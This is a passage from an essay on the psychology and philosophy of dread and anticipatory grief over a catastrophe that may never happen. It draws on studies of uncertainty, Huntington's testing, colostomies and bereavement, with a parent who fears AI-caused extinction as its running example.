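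The researchers used the volunteers' guesses to work out what each one probably believed about the rocks at each moment. They distinguished three kinds of uncertainty, which they illustrate with football. The first is like a goalkeeper slipping, which nobody can predict. The second is like a team after a summer of new signings, when nobody yet knows how good it is. The third is like a club that keeps changing its manager, so that what people have learned about the team soon goes out of date.

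Stress rose with the element of chance in what would happen next. Volunteers reported the most stress when they believed the odds of a shock were even, and their pupil and sweat responses followed the same pattern. Recent shocks also raised stress, but uncertainty had an additional effect. The researchers estimated that this pattern best described about 41 per cent of the volunteers, more than any of the three rival patterns.

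The stress may have helped the volunteers. Those whose stress rose and fell more closely with uncertainty guessed better (the correlation was 0.37 for reported stress and 0.62 for pupil size), perhaps because stress made them pay attention when there was most to learn. People who scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty tended to have smaller pupils, the opposite of what we would expect if intolerance simply amplified the body's reaction.

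### Expected loss and uncertainty

Economists usually measure how bad a risk is by its expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Expected loss rises steadily as a catastrophe becomes more likely, whereas uncertainty rises and then falls. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for an event with probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. De Berker and colleagues used a simpler measure, p(1 − p), which has the same general shape. It is exactly half the share of switches between good and bad outcomes in the earlier model of Hume's wavering imagination. For a harm of size 100, the figures are:

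| Credence | Expected loss | Entropy (bits) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Distress probably depends on more than uncertainty. A person who thinks a catastrophe 90 per cent likely is as uncertain as one who thinks it 10 per cent likely, but her expected loss is nine times as large, and it is hard to believe that the two would feel the same.

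It seems more likely that people respond to both the expected loss and the uncertainty. Suppose that a person's distress is a·p + b·H, where p is the probability she gives the harm, H is her uncertainty in bits, and a and b are how much she minds the expected loss and the uncertainty. At even odds her distress is a/2 + b. If she learns that the harm is certain, her distress becomes a, so the news is a relief only if b is more than half of a. If the news raises her credence only to 90 per cent, b must be more than about three quarters of a. Learning that the harm will not happen always helps, because both terms fall to zero. This is only a sketch, but it suggests that certainty is more likely to be a relief when the harm is small. Someone may be glad to hear that his train is definitely cancelled, but few people mind uncertainty half as much as they mind the death of everyone they know.

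The experiment with the rocks can't settle how people weigh the two. If the rocks appeared about equally often, volunteers could expect roughly as many shocks in a predictable stretch as in an unpredictable one. That was a good way to separate uncertainty from pain, but the stress ratings therefore don't show how a person feels when she faces a steady 90 per cent chance of harm. No shock was certain, either. In *Dread of uncertain pain*, Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017) used one cue that always led to a shock and another that led to a shock half the time. They reported high anxiety after the unpredictable cue, although it brought only half as many shocks.

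There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to one event years away. The volunteers found out within seconds whether they had been right and could do better next time, which nobody could do after human extinction. They also knew the rules and could learn the odds, while most of the doubt about AI is more like the doubt about the new football team, where people don't know the odds. The harm was a brief shock that volunteers knew they would get over. De Berker and colleagues don't claim that chronic stress works the same way as the short-lived stress they measured.

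### Dread when nothing is in doubt

Waiting would still be distressing if people were certain of the outcome. In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006) studied people who knew exactly what was coming. Medical Xpress (2006) reports that 32 people each received 96 shocks while in a brain scanner. Before each shock, the experimenters told them how strong it would be, as a percentage of the most they could stand, and how long they would have to wait.

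Afterwards the participants chose between shocks. In an example from Blakeslee's *Study Points to a Solution for Dread*, they could have 90 per cent of their maximum voltage after three seconds or 60 per cent after 27 seconds. Twenty-three people preferred a shorter wait when the voltage was the same, but wouldn't accept more pain to get it. The other nine took the stronger shock if it came sooner. These "extreme dreaders" also rated the longer waits as more unpleasant, according to BPS Research Digest's *Brain dread* (2006). During the wait, activity rose in brain areas involved in pain. A news release from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, linked those areas with attention more than with fear.

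So more than a quarter of these people would accept extra pain to escape a wait of less than half a minute, even with nothing in doubt. Unlike them, someone who is sure that a catastrophe will come in 2030 can't shorten the wait.

Dread doesn't seem to build up evenly over a long wait. Story and colleagues found that 26 of their 33 participants preferred to have a given pain sooner, but that the preference levelled off at long delays. The best explanation of their data was that dread grows faster and faster as the pain approaches. Suppose dread halves with each additional month before a harm, and the last month of waiting causes 1 unit of dread. The total dread is then 1.5 units for a two-month wait and almost exactly 2 for a four-year wait. In the earlier formula, every period of waiting added the same amount. On these figures, a catastrophe expected in 2030 would mostly spoil the last few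 months before it.

That assumes a known date, and Jurkovic gave only a deadline. *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance* reports that when people don't know when a threat will arrive, their anxiety grows with its hazard rate, the chance that it comes now given that it hasn't come already. If Ruth is sure that a catastrophe will come between 2027 and 2030, with each year equally likely, her hazard rate is 25 per cent in the first year, 33 in the second, 50 in the third and 100 in the last. If Daniel thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe, spread equally over the same years, his hazard rate rises from 12.5 per cent to 20. Each year that passes without a catastrophe should therefore raise Ruth's anxiety much more than Daniel's, if she really is certain.

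### When feelings count towards the outcome

Standard economic theory judges a choice by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and ignores how the person feels in the meantime. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended it to include feelings that people have before uncertainty is resolved. In a simple version with a single possible harm x, the total value is

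V = A(p) + p · v(x)

where p is the person's credence, v(x) is again the value of the harm itself, and A(p) is the value of how she feels while she waits. The standard theory has only the second term.

The first term matters when someone decides whether to take a test for an untreatable disease. On average, the test doesn't change the second term, because it doesn't alter anyone's chance of having the disease, but it does change how the person feels while waiting. Suppose a woman has an even chance of being ill. Her feelings are worth −20 if she knows she is ill, 0 if she knows she isn't, and −14 if she doesn't know. Taking the test gives her an average of −10, so she should take it. Her brother may be able to put the matter out of his mind while there is still a chance that he is well, so that not knowing is worth only −6 to him. He should refuse the test, and both choices are rational.

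Anticipatory feelings can also make people change their minds. A man may sell his shares in June because he can't face worrying about them until December. By the last day of November, owning them would mean only one more night of worry, and he may wish he had kept them. Caplin and Leahy call this time inconsistency, and showed that such feelings might affect the prices of shares and other assets.

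The simple version assumes that the feeling attached to each belief stays the same over time. But if the woman learns that she is ill and feels −20 in the first week, she may feel very different a year later.

### Learning about Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease provides a rare chance to see what happens when people learn of a distant and untreatable harm. *Quality of Life in Prodromal HD* explains that a fault in a single gene causes the disease, which gradually takes away people's control over their muscles, emotions and thinking. The child of someone with the faulty gene has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. Anyone who inherits it will develop the disease unless they die of something else first, and there is no cure.

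Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias complex*, introduced the dilemma of testing for Huntington's disease with the blind seer's words to Oedipus: "It is but sorrow to be wise when wisdom profits not". According to *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a few centres offered testing from 1986, though researchers didn't identify the faulty gene until 1993. The early tests traced genetic markers near the gene through a family, so they could greatly change a person's estimated risk but couldn't give a certain answer.

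In *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington’s Disease*, Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992) followed three groups for a year, made up of people whose risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. At twelve months, both groups whose risk had changed were less depressed and had greater well-being than the unchanged group (P ≤ 0.049). The unchanged group's well-being was below its starting level at every follow-up (P ≤ 0.045).

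People who had received bad news were better off than people who had received none, but this doesn't mean that bad news made anyone happier than before. Part of the gap arose because the unchanged group got worse, and that group wasn't typical of people living with uncertainty. Its members had come forward for testing and ended up without an answer, some perhaps because the test was uninformative and others because they lost their nerve. Disappointment could explain their decline as well as uncertainty could. The upper limit of 0.049 is also only just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so at least one of the comparisons was barely significant.

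A bigger problem is that everyone in the study had volunteered. Many people at risk do not want the test. In a Slovak survey, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, respondents at risk were determined not to take it because they feared stigma and learning something they could never unlearn. The people in the Canadian study may have been like the woman who would rather know, and the Slovak respondents like her brother. If so, Wiggins and colleagues found that certainty, or something close to it, can be good for people who want it, but telling everyone might be cruel.

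Some people coped badly even with good news. Huggins, Bloch and colleagues (1992), in *Predictive testing for Huntington disease in Canada*, reported unexpected adverse effects in about 10 per cent of 105 people who had learned that their risk was lower. Someone who grew up expecting to die at fifty may have avoided marriage or a career, and then has to plan for another thirty years.

### Permanent and reversible colostomies

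A Huntington's test result concerns a future loss. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) studied patients whose loss had already happened. They had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, in which a surgeon brings part of the bowel out through the abdomen so that waste passes into a bag. A surgeon can sometimes reverse the operation later. The researchers predicted that patients with a permanent bag would adapt better than patients who might get rid of theirs.

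Of the 71 patients in the analysis, 41 said their operation was reversible and 30 said it was permanent. They answered questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. Over that period, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group. The patients also rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). These ratings rose from 5.57 to 6.89 in the permanent group and fell from 5.80 to 5.29 in the reversible group.

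The falls in the reversible group were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence shows only that one group improved and the other didn't. Both groups reported similar trouble with leaks and other symptoms, so symptoms are unlikely to explain why only one improved. Smith and colleagues suggested that hope makes it harder to adapt. Accepting a loss hurts, and people may put it off while they think they might not have to. They may also keep comparing life with the bag to life without it.

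This is probably the best-known evidence that certainty about a bad outcome helps people bear it, but it is weaker than it looks. By six months, 13 patients had already had the operation reversed, and the researchers left out their later scores. The reversible group's final average therefore came from people who were still waiting, some of whom had presumably expected to be rid of the bag by then. Only 14 patients in that group completed both the first and last questionnaires, compared with 19 in the permanent group. Patients who dropped out had started with similar well-being to those who stayed, but that doesn't rule out later disappointment.

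The permanent group also included far more cancer patients, 18 out of 30 compared with 7 out of 41. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of interview studies, found that some patients come to see the bag as something they had to accept to survive, and speak of a second chance. If the permanent group grew happier partly because its members had survived cancer, certainty explains less of the improvement. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the reason for surgery, but with so few patients the adjustment can only be rough.

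Other research suggests that adaptation is less dependable. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012), including several of the same researchers, found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected to improve significantly but reported little improvement. Patients in *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies due to colorectal cancer* said their colostomies were endurable, but that one does not get used to them.

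### What people need in order to adapt

Colostomy patients who adapt have a lot to help them. *Living with a Stoma* lists a partner who accepts the change, a job to return to, and support from family, friends and nurses. One patient in the review of interview studies took jewellery-making and painting classes three days a week and chatted with friends. These people had lost something serious, but most of their lives remained, so they could rebuild around the loss.

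Human extinction would take people's partners, jobs and friends all at once. Survivors of an AI takeover might get used to it, as people have got used to many kinds of rule, but anyone who adapts to extinction has to do it beforehand. A man with a colostomy gradually learns to live with it by dealing with the bag every day, but Ruth can't practise living without her daughter's future while she is still packing her daughter's school lunch.

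People who carry the Huntington's gene are closer to Ruth's position, because their loss is still to come. But they can tell their relatives, make a will and decide whether to have children, and they know the world will go on without them. It is hard to see how she could put her affairs in order for a catastrophe that would leave no heirs.

Ruth doesn't have a firm result, either. At even odds, she and Daniel are in much the same position as the people whose Huntington's risk was unchanged, or the patients waiting to hear whether a surgeon could reverse their operation. She could get whatever relief certainty offers only by treating an open question as settled. If governments then agreed to slow AI down, she might feel like a patient who has got used to his bag and is then offered a place on the waiting list for surgery.

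## Grief that begins before the loss

Researchers call grief like Ruth's, for someone who is still alive, anticipatory grief. Psychiatrists saw it in soldiers' families during the Second World War, and researchers have since studied it mainly in people caring for a relative with cancer or dementia. They disagree about what exactly these people have lost, and about whether grieving early reduces their grief later.

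### A soldier comes home

Erich Lindemann, a Boston psychiatrist, described anticipatory grief at the end of a 1944 paper on bereavement, later published in Hungarian as *Az akut gyász tünettana és kezelése* (Lindemann, 1998). His 101 patients included relatives of people killed in the Coconut Grove nightclub fire. The patients' grief came in waves lasting twenty minutes to an hour, with a tight throat, constant sighing and so little strength that climbing stairs seemed almost impossible. They kept picturing the dead person, blamed themselves for small failings and grew irritable with friends who tried to help.

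To his surprise, Lindemann found genuine grief in patients whose relatives had merely joined the armed forces. One patient worried so much about the possible death of a father or son that she went through every phase of grief. She became depressed, thought about him constantly, pictured all the ways he might die and worked out how she would have to adjust. Lindemann thought this could protect people against sudden news of a death, but could also do harm if the relative survived. One soldier, just back from the front, complained that his wife no longer loved him and wanted an immediate divorce. Lindemann concluded that she had grieved so effectively that she had let him go.

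The story doesn't prove much. Wartime couples often married in a hurry and then spent years apart, and the wife may have met someone else. Lindemann mentioned other cases like it but didn't say how many there were. He also didn't count the wives who had grieved in the same way and were delighted to have their husbands back.

This grief is also surprising given the odds. About 16 million Americans served in the war and some 400,000 died, or one in forty. If people feel sorrow only once a loss is certain, a typical soldier's wife should have felt fear rather than grief. Perhaps she thought his death was far more likely than it was. Or perhaps, like the mother of the missing son, she grieved for his company, which she had certainly lost.

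### Worry and grief about the same death

A man whose wife has terminal cancer will probably both worry about her death and grieve over it. He worries about whether the next scan will be bad, whether she will be in pain and whether another hospital would have done better, and he grieves for the retirement they had planned. A good scan may ease his worry for a week, but it won't give him back the retirement if she is still going to die.

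He responds to worry by looking for information or something to do, and to grief by remembering, missing her and beginning to say goodbye, but the two are hard to separate in practice. *Mourning a death foretold* (McCarroll and Yan, 2024) reviews research on caregivers in which husbands and wives already miss the future they had planned together and also worry about how they will make decisions alone. Uncertainty about the future seems to be a normal part of anticipatory grief, even when nobody doubts that the patient will die.

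### What has Els lost?

*Anticipatory Grief in Dementia* (Lemos Dekker, 2022) describes families from 18 months of fieldwork in Dutch nursing homes. One daughter, Els, had a mother who could no longer get out of bed or speak. Els wanted to talk to her about things in her own life and couldn't. She felt that she had been saying goodbye throughout the illness and was left with "a fragment, a kind of mother".

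One explanation is that Els is grieving for losses that have already happened. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe holds that grief is about losing possibilities that gave a person's life its structure, and some of these disappear well before a death. In a passage that McCarroll and Yan quote, he writes that "the anticipated loss of possibilities is also an actual loss of possibilities". A couple who had planned to retire to Portugal lose that plan when they learn that one of them has six months to live.

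This view is attractive because it makes anticipatory grief ordinary. Els is grieving for a loss that has already happened, so nobody needs to explain how she can grieve in advance. If her mother lived for another ten years in exactly her present condition, Els would surely go on missing their conversations, so her grief can't be only about the coming death.

But the view depends on the prognosis being right. If the doctors have mixed up two sets of results, the couple can still go to Portugal, though they believed they couldn't. The soldier's wife had lost her husband's company for a time, but not their life together after the war. To explain why she also grieved for that life, we need to know how a future that may never come can affect someone now.

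McCarroll and Yan think that memory and imagination bring the loss to mind. They agree with Ratcliffe that grief concerns lost possibilities and that many of these losses belong to the present, but they think the present alone isn't enough. Els experiences her mother's silence as a loss because she remembers the advice her mother used to give. She can also imagine the funeral and her first birthday without her mother. Psychologists use the term "mental time travel" for this ability to relive one's own past and picture one's own future. It differs from knowing a fact about the future, such as how long people with dementia usually live, which Els might recite without feeling anything.

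According to McCarroll and Yan, someone who imagines a death predicts how she will feel and then starts to feel it. She may also begin to work out who she will be without the other person. For example, a daughter who has organised her week around nursing home visits for four years may start wondering, before her parent dies, how she will spend her Sundays.

Unlike the list of present losses, this account explains why grief comes and goes while the illness stays the same. Els might be calm all morning as she sorts her mother's laundry, then weep when an old shopping list in her mother's handwriting brings back a memory, even though she has lost nothing more since breakfast.

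Imagining a death can produce fear as easily as grief, which is a weakness in McCarroll and Yan's account. They cite research in which people who couldn't form mental images reacted less strongly to frightening stories, but that is evidence about fear rather than grief. They also require the griever to think the loss is likely, since idly daydreaming about a death doesn't usually cause grief. The soldier's wife is a difficult case for them, unless she misjudged the odds or imagining a death vividly enough can cause grief without that belief.

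Varga and Gallagher, in *Anticipatory-Vicarious Grief*, also think that anticipatory grief like Els's is partly about present losses, but they consider it mostly about the death to come. They mainly discuss a different grief, which a person feels when she thinks about what her own death will do to the people she leaves behind. Els's mother might have felt it early in her illness, lying awake and imagining Els with nobody to telephone after her death. Her grief would be vicarious, or felt on someone else's behalf, even if Els hadn't yet begun to grieve. We can similarly be embarrassed for a friend who hasn't noticed his own blunder.

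The case for calling this grief rests on the idea that some people are irreplaceable. Varga and Gallagher argue that if an exact replica of a dead person would end someone's distress, then that distress was never grief. Life insurance can relieve a mother's worry about who will pay her daughter Els's rent, but not her distress that nobody else can be a mother to Els. Varga and Gallagher add that anxiety merely cuts people off from the world for a while, whereas this kind of grief makes them think about their commitments from the point of view of those they love. The mother might write Els a letter or end an old quarrel.

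Psychiatrists use the term preparatory grief for what people feel as their own deaths approach. This grief must include more than sorrow over how their deaths will hurt others. A man with no family, for example, may be deeply sad about the books he won't finish, even if nobody else will suffer for that.

Present losses explain most of what Els describes. But Ruth's daughter is healthy and does well at school. Ruth has lost her confidence in the future, but nearly everything else she weeps over is imagined, so McCarroll and Yan's account fits her better than it fits Els.

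### Whether grieving early leaves less for later

Freud thought that mourners had to detach themselves from the person they had lost, and later writers called this grief work. If the amount of work is fixed, people who start before the loss should finish sooner. Lemos Dekker reports that the psychologist Therese Rando proposed six to eighteen months as the best length for anticipatory grief.

Some early researchers tested the idea by asking how long the dead person had been ill. *Anticipatory Grief and Widowhood* (1973), a letter to a psychiatric journal, discusses a study of widows, aged 61 on average, in which the length of the husband's illness made no difference to the widow's symptoms. The letter compares this result with research by Colin Murray Parkes and colleagues on younger Americans. Parkes's group later reported that people widowed with very little warning recovered worse. Both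 results could be right, because a death at 30 is more of a shock than a death at 70. But the length of an illness shows only how much time a wife had to grieve before the death. She may have spent it hoping for a cure, or been too tired from nursing her husband to think about anything else.

Later researchers measured grief directly. In 2016 Mette Kjærgaard Nielsen and colleagues published a systematic review of studies of people caring for dying relatives. They found no good evidence that grieving beforehand makes bereavement easier. Caregivers who grieved more intensely before the death, or who felt unprepared for it, tended to do worse afterwards. In a large Danish study published in 2017, about 15 per cent of caregivers had severe grief while the patient was still alive.

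These results don't show that early grief does any harm. A woman who is very close to her husband will probably grieve more than most people both before and after he dies, and so will someone who is prone to depression. In an invented example, suppose that grief before a death is half of a person's attachment, and that grief afterwards is the whole of her attachment minus 0.4 for every unit of grief she has already felt:

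| | Attachment | Grief before | Grief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close wife** | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| **Distant wife** | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

Early grief helps both wives, since without it they would later have scored 10 and 4. But a researcher comparing them would find that the one who grieved more beforehand also grieved more afterwards. Researchers can't assign people to grieve or not, so it's hard to separate the effect of early grief from the effect of being someone who grieves a lot. Six years after the review by Nielsen and colleagues, Lemos Dekker still found no clear consensus.

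Still, researchers haven't found the large benefit that Rando's theory predicts. The finding about preparedness is more useful, because a person can be prepared without having grieved much. A husband may know what his wife's last days will be like, have talked to her about the funeral and have learned to cook, yet have hardly wept. If these preparations help him, advice to mourn in advance may focus on the wrong thing.

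The families Lemos Dekker met also cast doubt on the assumption that grieving means letting go. While they grieved, they kept looking for things they could still do with the person they were losing. Patrick felt he had already lost his mother, yet he visited her every Sunday. If grief doesn't require detachment, the soldier's wife could have grieved for her husband while still loving him.

### When nobody can confirm the loss

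Pauline Boss, a family therapist, introduced the term ambiguous loss after studying the families of American servicemen who had gone missing in Vietnam. A missing man is physically absent but still present in his family's thoughts. Boss later used the term for dementia, where a person is physically present but in other ways seems to be gone. Els expects a death and also can't say how much of her mother is left.

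Families of missing people often can't decide how to live. A wife doesn't know whether to keep her husband's clothes or whether she is free to marry again, and if she holds a funeral, his mother may accuse her of giving up on him. The evidence is mixed on whether such uncertainty is worse than knowing that the person is dead. In Bosnia, Steve Powell and colleagues found more severe grief and depression among women whose husbands were missing after the war than among women who knew that their husbands were dead. But in Colombia, Carina Heeke and colleagues found that prolonged grief was no more common among relatives of people who had disappeared than among relatives of people who had died.

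In the Colombian study, relatives who hoped more strongly that the missing person was alive tended to have worse grief. This resembles the finding about patients who hoped to have their colostomies reversed. But the hope may not have caused the grief. A mother who misses her son terribly may also find it hardest to believe that he is dead.

Boss doesn't try to give these families closure, because nobody can honestly offer it. She encourages them to hold two thoughts together, such as "he is probably dead, and he may come back". Ruth could use a similar pair of thoughts without lying to herself. But her situation differs from theirs. A missing man is already either alive or dead, and someone might find his body tomorrow, whereas the outcome Ruth fears hasn't happened yet and may depend partly on what people do.

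### The evidence against stages

Most people who know anything about the psychology of grief have heard that it comes in five stages: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross set them out in *On Death and Dying* (1969), after interviewing dying patients. The stages first described people anticipating their own deaths, and only later became a popular account of bereavement.

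Richardson (2024), in *Shared emotion without togetherness*, calls the idea that grief follows a few predictable stages empirically ill-supported. In the best-known test, Paul Maciejewski and colleagues (2007) followed 233 bereaved people for up to two years, using a sequence similar to Kübler-Ross's: disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance. Acceptance was the most common reaction even in the early months, when the sequence predicts disbelief. Yearning, which isn't one of Kübler-Ross's stages, was the most common painful reaction.

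When the researchers adjusted the five reactions to a common scale, the reactions did peak in the predicted order. Some people took this as support for stages, but these were group averages, which can follow that order even if no individual does. If half of a group is angry in March and the other half is depressed in June, the group's average moves from anger to depression.

George Bonanno and colleagues interviewed older married people, then followed 205 of them for 18 months after their spouses died. Their depression did not follow a single sequence. Nearly half had little depression at any point, and about a tenth were depressed before the death but improved afterwards, some perhaps because a long illness or an unhappy marriage was over.

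The five stages of grief are especially misleading when people might still prevent the loss. A doctor who sees a dying patient "bargaining" assumes, usually rightly, that the patient can't prevent his death. If Daniel writes to his representative to ask for a slowdown in AI, a friend who knows the stages might tell him that he is bargaining and will reach acceptance in time. But the friend would be assuming that the catastrophe will happen without giving any reason to expect it.

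### Grieving for land and ice

In a 2018 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis defined ecological grief to include grief over environmental losses that people expect as well as those they have already suffered. They drew on their research with Inuit communities in northern Labrador and farmers in the Western Australian Wheatbelt.

Some of this grief is for physical losses, such as topsoil a farmer has watched blow away. Some is for knowledge that no longer works. A hunter may have learned from his father how to tell when the sea ice will bear a sled. If the ice now forms later and breaks up without the old signs, relying on what he knows could get him killed, and he has nothing reliable to teach his son. Cunsolo and Ellis found that people in this position could feel they had lost part of who they were, and also described grief for losses still to come, as when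 parents think about what the land will be like for their children.

Grief over lost knowledge fits the philosophers' accounts well. Richardson argues that people grieve for lost possibilities on which their sense of identity depended, which is why they don't grieve for a lost umbrella. The hunter still has his house and family, but being a hunter was a large part of his identity.

Communities can lose such things together. Richardson discusses a father and son who had always communicated through the boy's mother. After she died, they could no longer talk easily, a loss that belonged to them jointly. She argues that a group can share grief without everyone feeling the same. A village that can no longer hunt on the ice might be grieving together even if one man is furious and his brother sits at home.

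Cunsolo and Ellis relied mostly on interviews with people who live close to the land. That is a good way to learn what ecological grief is like but not how common it is, and it can't show whether someone in a city who reads about coral reefs feels the same thing. They also observed that others often fail to recognise such grief. Kenneth Doka, who studies bereavement, calls this disenfranchised grief. For example, a farmer who has lost his soil rarely receives the meals that people bring to a widow.

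An expected loss is easier to grieve when part of it has already happened. The hunter who mourns the ice of 2050 has seen the ice of recent winters, and Els knows roughly what the next step in her mother's illness will be because she has watched the earlier ones. Ruth has to imagine all of the catastrophe she expects, because no part of it has reached her family.

### Where the comparison with bereavement fails

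After a death, the survivor gradually learns from daily life that the person is gone. One of Lindemann's patients, a 40-year-old woman whose husband had died in the fire, at first imagined that he had gone to work. Every evening she pictured him coming home to play with the dog and hug their child, but he didn't come. She accepted that he was dead after about ten days. Ruth learns the opposite from daily life, because her daughter comes home from school every afternoon.

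Richardson describes grief as a process that tends towards recognising a loss and adjusting to it, whether or not the grieving person intends this. When nobody has died, there may be no such end to reach. Ruth can recognise that her daughter is in danger, but if she adjusts to the girl's death, she could be adjusting to something that never happens.

This can do harm if adjusting means withdrawing. If Ruth stops saving for university, or holds back a little from her daughter so that losing her will hurt less, the girl will suffer for it even if she lives to be ninety. But mourning in advance can also be a way of staying involved. Günther Anders imagined a Noah who mourned the flood's victims beforehand so that people would prevent it, and Patrick's Sunday visits suggest that private grief can keep people involved too. Whether it is fitting to grieve for a loss that may be averted is a separate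 question.

The person grieving may also die in the catastrophe. A husband who grieves for his dying wife expects to outlive her, and McCarroll and Yan think that part of his grief is working out who he will be after her death. If AI kills everyone, Ruth will have no later life to prepare for. She also cannot grieve in quite the way that Varga and Gallagher describe, for a daughter who has to live without her, because her daughter will be dead too. She could if she expected to die in a takeover that her daughter survived.

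Richardson gives an example closer to Ruth's situation. A parent learns of the death of a child she never expected to see again, perhaps because the child was adopted or had left on a long journey through space. The parent's own life will go on much as before, and her grief may be entirely about the happiness the child could have had. Ruth could grieve in the same way for her daughter's adult life, whether or not she expected to see it.

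## Whether it is fitting to fear or grieve a loss that may never happen

Ruth is grieving for an adult life that her daughter may still have. If the girl reaches forty, her mother's grief may seem to have been a mistake. Daniel may also turn out to have lost sleep over something that never happened, but it is less clear that he would have been mistaken, because he believed only that the catastrophe was possible.

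### Accurate, useful and admirable emotions

People can have good reasons to feel an emotion that doesn't fit its object. Schönherr (2019), in *Love, Death, Grief*, borrows the example of a torturer who promises to free his prisoner if the prisoner admires him. The prisoner would benefit from admiring the torturer, if he could, but that wouldn't make the torturer admirable.

In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson made a related point about morality. A woman who envies a friend's promotion may be mean-spirited, but if the promotion is worth having and she lacks it, her envy is accurate. D'Arms and Jacobson used the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao disputes how widely their distinction applies but calls their paper canonical.

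The distinction rules out some quick arguments about Ruth. Her sister might tell her to stop grieving because she is frightening the child. That is a good reason to stop, but the grief could still be accurate. Ruth might answer that somebody ought to mourn humanity now, since nobody will be able to do it afterwards. This is the same sort of reason as the prisoner's, and it doesn't mean that humanity has already been lost.

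D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguished an emotion's kind from its intensity, which they called its shape and size. A man who cries for a week over a broken mug feels the right kind of emotion too strongly. If the mug is intact, even mild sadness is the wrong kind of emotion.

### The argument against grieving early

The main argument against Ruth's grief is that it is the wrong kind of emotion:

1. To grieve for something is to take it as lost.
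2. A loss that may never happen has not happened yet.
3. So anyone who grieves over such a loss takes as lost something that isn't.
4. An emotion is unfitting if its object lacks the property that the emotion ascribes to it.
5. So it is unfitting to grieve over a loss that may never happen.

No similar argument works against fear, because a danger exists before the harm does and was still a danger if the harm never comes. Schönherr quotes the philosopher Bennett Helm's example of a man who is afraid when the boy next door throws a ball that almost smashes his vase. The man's fear was fitting even though the vase survived, because the ball did come close. If he had wept for the vase while the ball was in the air, his grief would not have been fitting.

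Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, say that grief over environmental damage, like guilt and anger, tends to be backward-looking, while anxiety tends to be forward-looking. This tendency isn't enough to establish the first step. In a footnote, they accept that people can feel guilty in advance or anxious about the past, so Ruth can't be wrong merely because her grief is about the future.

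The second step doesn't depend on how likely the loss is. A man whose wife is certain to die of cancer hasn't lost her yet either, so the argument seems to imply that he shouldn't grieve until she is dead, which few people would accept. A defender of the argument could say that grief fits whatever is lost or certain to be lost, which would allow the husband to grieve but not Ruth.

Ruth has a bolder answer. If a catastrophe kills her daughter in 2030, it is already true today that the girl will have no adult life, whether or not anyone can know it. Whether fear of a shark is fitting depends on what is in the water, and not on what the swimmer can tell. Perhaps the fittingness of Ruth's grief likewise depends on what happens in 2030. (Some philosophers would deny that there is any fact about 2030 yet, since people can still affect it.)

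This doesn't help Ruth much, because at even odds she has no better evidence for grieving over her daughter's death than for celebrating the daughter's fortieth birthday. A gambler who feels certain that a coin will land heads isn't justified even if it does, and Ruth's grief could likewise turn out to be fitting only by luck.

### Defences of Ruth's grief

In the passage that McCarroll and Yan quote, Ratcliffe explains grief before an expected death as a response to something already lost. Ruth could say that she too has already lost something, because she can no longer count on her daughter growing up. But a coin toss doesn't close off any possibilities, and her daughter can still grow up.

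If Ruth has lost her security, that is a real loss, and grief is the right kind of emotion. But it is a much smaller loss than the loss of a daughter, so if she is grieving only for her security, her grief is probably too strong. She also may not have had any security to lose. A man whose bank quietly collapses in March may feel secure until he reads about it in June, but his savings are already gone by then, and he loses only his peace of mind when he finds out. If AI was already dangerous before Ruth read the letter, she has lost a false belief that her family was safe, though she did sleep better when she believed it.

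The loss of a plan, such as the university fund, can't justify her grief either if the grief led her to give it up. Cancelling the fund does end that plan, but she would have cancelled it because she was already treating her daughter's future as lost.

Another defence is that Ruth is grieving over something she imagines. Readers cry at the death of Anna Karenina without believing that anyone has died, and their sadness fits the story. If Ruth's grief is like theirs, she isn't wrong about the world. But then she has no more reason to act on her grief than they have to act on their sadness, and she should be able to put it aside as they do when they close the novel. McCarroll and Yan would also doubt that she is only imagining, since on their account she must think the loss likely.

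Ruth could say instead that her grief is conditional, and that she grieves only if the catastrophe is coming. A bet can be conditional in this way, since the bookmaker returns the stakes if the race doesn't take place. But if 2030 passes safely, Ruth will still have grieved. Conditional grief seems to be no more than a readiness to grieve if the bad news comes, and nearly every parent has that readiness without crying.

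Finally, Ruth could match her grief to her credence. Since she puts the odds at one half, she would grieve half as much as if her daughter had died. This is attractive because her grief would depend on the evidence, and would almost disappear if the odds fell to 2 per cent. But half-strength grief suits a smaller loss, not a great loss that may never happen. The same odds would also justify half-strength joy that her daughter will grow up. Hume called this mixture of grief and joy fear, so if Ruth matched all her feelings to the odds, she would end up feeling as Daniel does.

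The rule also has strange results when the loss is very large. A 1 per cent chance that eight billion people will die is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the number killed in the Second World War, so the rule implies that everyone who accepts that estimate ought to grieve as they would for a world war. Schönherr's view suggests one way to avoid this. He holds that a death gives someone a reason to grieve only if they had the right relationship with the person, such as love. On that view, Ruth has a reason to grieve for her daughter that she doesn't have for 80 million strangers.

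Of these defences, the appeal to what she has already lost seems the strongest, but it covers only part of what she feels.

### If no one comes after us

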